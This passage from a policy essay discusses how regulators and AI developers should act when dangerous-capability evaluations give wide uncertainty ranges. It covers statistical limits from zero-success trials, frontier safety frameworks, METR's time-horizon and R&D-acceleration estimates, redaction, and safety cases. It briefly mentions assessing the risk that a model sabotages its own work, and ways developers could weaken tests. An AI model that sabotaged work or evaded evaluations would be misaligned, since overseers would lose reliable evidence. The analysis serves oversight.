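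The regulator can work out in advance how much evidence would change the decision. With the lower limit at 10%, release becomes the better choice once the upper limit falls below 30%. To get there, evaluators would need to show that just over 100 of the 300 refused tasks are beyond the model's ability. A regulator who always acts on the upper limit would need them to show this for at least 150.

A regulator who would otherwise restrict the model can gain at most 15 units from learning its true rate. That gain comes if the rate turns out to be 10% and the regulator releases the model instead. Testing is not worth doing for this decision alone if its expense and any losses from delay total more than 15 units. Testing a random sample of the refused tasks may be enough, as with other missing outcomes.

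The regulator has to choose a temporary policy while testing continues. Suppose the tests take a month and the model would be useful for a year. The loss from restricting it for that month is at most a twelfth of 15 units, or 1.25. The loss from releasing it for that month could be a twelfth of 45 units, or 3.75, if the harm stops when access ends. If the developer publishes the weights during that month, the regulator can't take them back, and the harm may continue for the whole year.

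## How safety frameworks and laws treat uncertain results

AI developers and governments have written rules about when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Few of these rules mention ranges, but under any of them an evaluation can produce a range that extends both above and below the threshold. The outcome then often depends on a few words in the threshold's definition.

Let *L* and *U* again be the limits of the feasible set for a dangerous ability, and *t* the threshold. Some rules require action once the ability is shown (*L* is above *t*). Others require action unless it is ruled out (*U* is below *t*). In the regulator's example, where the set runs from 10% to 40% and the threshold is 25%, the developer may release the model under the first kind of rule but not under the second. The second kind also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to prove that the model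 is not dangerous, whereas under the first somebody has to prove that it is.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic acted on the second kind of rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy at the time required it to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was under it. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it added stronger protections against theft of the model and against questions about such weapons.

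The same difficulty soon arose with AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

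The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, uses different standards of evidence for different dangers. The biology thresholds cover AI systems "with the ability" to help make known weapons, or that "can" replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. This wording seems to require that the capability be shown. The threshold for sabotage applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a system could carry it out, which is close to applying whenever the capability hasn't been ruled out.

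The threshold for AI research mixes the two standards. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The second route has two conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed much to research.
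2. It must be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling.

The second condition requires only a possibility, but the first requires an observation or an expectation, and the policy does not specify how confident Anthropic has to be in either. If the best estimate of the speed-up is 1.9 and the range is 1.5 to 2.8, two careful readers could disagree about whether the company "expects" a doubling.

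For models past these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. This recommendation puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its competitors do not. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessments are good enough.

### Other frameworks and laws

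OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, although the word "reaches" suggests that a capability must be shown first. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly specify no level of assurance, so the company has committed to little.

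Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Since 2024, DeepMind has paired these levels with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds are meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level works like a guard band, and DeepMind chooses its width. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

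The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in allowing for uncertainty. Developers that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable with a safety margin included. The margin must account for possible errors in the assessment, such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and for later gains in capability and ways people might get around safeguards. Signatories must justify their decision, including the margin, in a report to the EU's AI Office.

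The Code does not fix the size of the margin, which can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a signatory will accept a success rate of up to 5% on a dangerous task, and its tests put the rate at no more than 3%. The model passes with a margin of 1 percentage point, which lowers the limit to 4%, but fails with a margin of 3 points, which lowers it to 2%.

California's SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to developers. It requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but it must prove that the developer broke a rule, such as one in the developer's own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach, though the version the legislature first passed would have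 banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Framework or law | What triggers action | Who decides or has to prove what | Allowance for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ability (biology), a plausible risk (sabotage), or progress that has doubled or that Anthropic expects to double (research) | Anthropic assesses itself, with outside review in some cases | Words such as "plausible" and "expect" |
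| OpenAI | A model reaches High or Critical | OpenAI's leaders decide, on advice from an internal group | No stated range or confidence level |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold or critical level | DeepMind decides | The gap between the two |
| EU Code | Risk is unacceptable once the margin is included | The developer has to justify going ahead | A safety margin of unspecified size |
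| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | The developer publishes its assessments, and the state has to prove a violation | None required |

None of them requires a developer to publish the lower and upper limits of a test result.

### What zero successes can prove

A developer that has to rule out an ability needs a test that can do so. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat ruling out an ability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects that assumption only if it would make so few successes very unlikely.

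Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%.

If a model never succeeds in testing, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Zero successes in 100 trials therefore rules out a rate of 10% at that confidence level, but not one of 2%. This gives little assurance if attackers can keep trying, because a model with a success rate of 2.95% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

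If the threshold is 1%, 100 trials cannot show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below it, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100. The evaluator needs 299 trials without a success, or 2,995 if the threshold is 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

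Even 299 trials would often fail to clear a safe model. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing them without a success. In a sequential test, the evaluator calculates after each trial how much better the results fit a low rate than the threshold rate, and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

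Testing for many dangers at once requires stricter limits, because each test is another chance to clear a model by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each test needs 528 trials without a success instead of 299.

All of this depends on the trials being independent. If the 100 trials are ten prompts with ten attempts each, and every attempt at a given prompt ends the same way, the evaluator effectively has ten trials and an upper limit of 26%. Real results can come close to this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

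The 3% limit also covers only the prompts and tools that the evaluator used. If attackers used them in 80% of their attempts and better ones in the other 20%, their overall success rate could be as high as 0.8 × 2.95% + 20%, or about 22%. More trials with the same prompts and tools would not reduce the 20%. So to rule out an ability, a developer also has to argue that its prompts and tools are at least as good as an attacker's.

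### A time horizon between 5 and 66 hours

The range can be wide even for an ability that researchers have tried hard to measure, as METR's time horizons show. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

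Suppose a framework required safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. The best estimate is far below that threshold, but the interval includes values above it. If the threshold were 8 hours, the best estimate would exceed it, but we could not conclude that the model had crossed it because the interval also includes values below 8 hours.

Cotra, of METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the best models can do nearly everything in the test suite, which has few very long tasks. Running the same tasks again would not solve this. If a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, the data give no upper limit for its horizon, and any limit comes from the assumed shape of the curve. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities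 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

The interval also leaves out some doubts about the method. METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

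The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours before any sampling error. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rule about how fast horizons grow would therefore have firmer support than one about how long they are, unless METR's human testers were systematically stronger on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not check.

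### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Anthropic's research threshold concerns the speed of progress, and estimates of that speed fall on both sides of it. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

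METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On the same day, METR published a longer assessment based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. The table gives its main estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For its overall judgment, METR used the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 as the baseline.

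| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

These figures neither establish a doubling nor rule one out. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That guess is very uncertain, but Anthropic's policy requires only that a substantial role for AI be plausible.

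People who compared the evidence with the policy's threshold came to different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing in a personal capacity and without access to the unredacted report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for investors, the company announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.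 METR (2026) also thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

Acting on an expectation makes sense for an early-warning threshold, because a developer that waits to observe a doubling may have little time left to prepare. Since the policy says "observe *or* expect", a forecast can only bring the trigger forward. Anthropic could not use a forecast of slower progress to cancel a doubling it had already observed. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

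For biology, Anthropic continued to rely on observed capability. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, although it already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the threshold for known weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. An "expect" clause for biology would address that worry only if someone could forecast the jump.

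According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause went beyond the measures Anthropic lists for the research threshold, such as security research, logs of all important development work and published risk reports. Anthropic's policy does commit it to delays in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

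### Evidence that readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company had the right to remove any non-public information and said it aimed to withhold what could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one.

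Redaction leaves outsiders with a wider feasible set than the evaluator has, and the developer chooses what to redact. Seeing the redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

Anthropic's policy already requires an external review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report and comments publicly on the reasoning and the redactions. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. In November the company met the threshold because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to reports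 on its current models.

In an outside review, METR (2026) judged that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

### Which rule rewards better tests

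A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to run whichever test makes release easiest. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 1% and evaluators use 95% confidence. The next table compares a dangerous model with a true success rate of 2% to a safe model with a true success rate of 0.1%.

| Independent trials | Chance of showing that the dangerous model is above 1% | Chance of ruling out that the safe model is above 1% |
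|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 300 | 39% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 99.6% |

If regulators act only on capability shown, the lower end of the feasible set, a developer with a dangerous model does best with ten trials, since it then escapes restriction 98% of the time. If they act on capability not ruled out, the upper end, ten trials can never clear any model, so a developer with a safe one has good reason to run a thousand. Only the second rule therefore rewards better tests. Using weak tools or making little effort to bring out a model's abilities also lowers the number of successes, which helps the developer under both rules unless the upper limit allows for what better tools might achieve.

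The main drawback of acting on the upper end is needless restriction. With 300 trials, evaluators would fail to clear the safe model about a quarter of the time. For some abilities, no affordable test can rule out enough, so the rule amounts to a ban that nobody voted for. Testing costs also fall hardest on small developers. Anthropic adds that if one company pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace. This is a reason to apply the rule to every developer, but it does not make the lower end a better guide to the danger.

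Under either rule, people can still choose assumptions that suit them. A developer that wanted to stay below a doubling could have quoted the 1.4 in METR's assessment, and a critic could have quoted the 2.9, since both figures come from defensible analyses. A developer could also run several tests and publish only the most favourable result, or argue for a narrow range using evidence it has redacted.

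The California law also discourages precise commitments, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. A promise such as "we will restrict any model whose upper limit exceeds 1%" is therefore riskier than a promise to exercise judgment. A regulator that wants numbers will probably have to require them from every developer.

### What a reporting rule would have to require

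The acceptable upper limit depends on how much harm people will tolerate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, such as a maximum increase in the chance of a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

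If society will accept a 0.1% chance per year of a successful attack, and attackers make ten serious attempts a year, the model's success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.01%. Establishing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a success. The 100 trials from earlier leave an upper limit almost 300 times too high.

For severe harms, developers will therefore have to combine tests with other arguments, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied an established method for judging such arguments to the claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks (*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, 2025). They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so helped improve the argument.

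Confidence in each claim of a safety case doesn't determine confidence in the whole case. Suppose a safety case needs four claims to be true, and experts give each a 90% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 66%. If nobody knows how they are related, a developer that reports 90% confidence in every claim has shown only that this chance is between 60% and 90%.

A useful reporting rule would make developers fix their assumptions, the threshold, the prompts and tools, and either the number of trials or the stopping rule before they start testing. The wording of the threshold matters as much as the rest. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for novel weapons in May. There may be good reasons for such changes, but a developer that changes a threshold while testing a model should report the result under both versions.

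Developers should also publish the record of every trial and the upper and lower limits under each set of assumptions. Where the evidence is confidential, an independent reviewer who has seen all of it could calculate and publish the limits. A competitor would learn little about how to train a model from knowing that the full evidence supports a speed-up of, for example, 1.6 to 2.6. The reviewer could also report whether the redacted evidence raised or lowered each limit.

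The rule also has to link each kind of result to an action. A regulator could require full safeguards when the lower limit is above the threshold. If only the upper limit is above it, the regulator could require temporary safeguards and set a deadline for further tests. Developers would still gain from better testing, and a safe model with an unlucky first test would not stay restricted indefinitely. Finally, an upper limit needs an expiry date because it holds only for the tools evaluators had when they tested the model.
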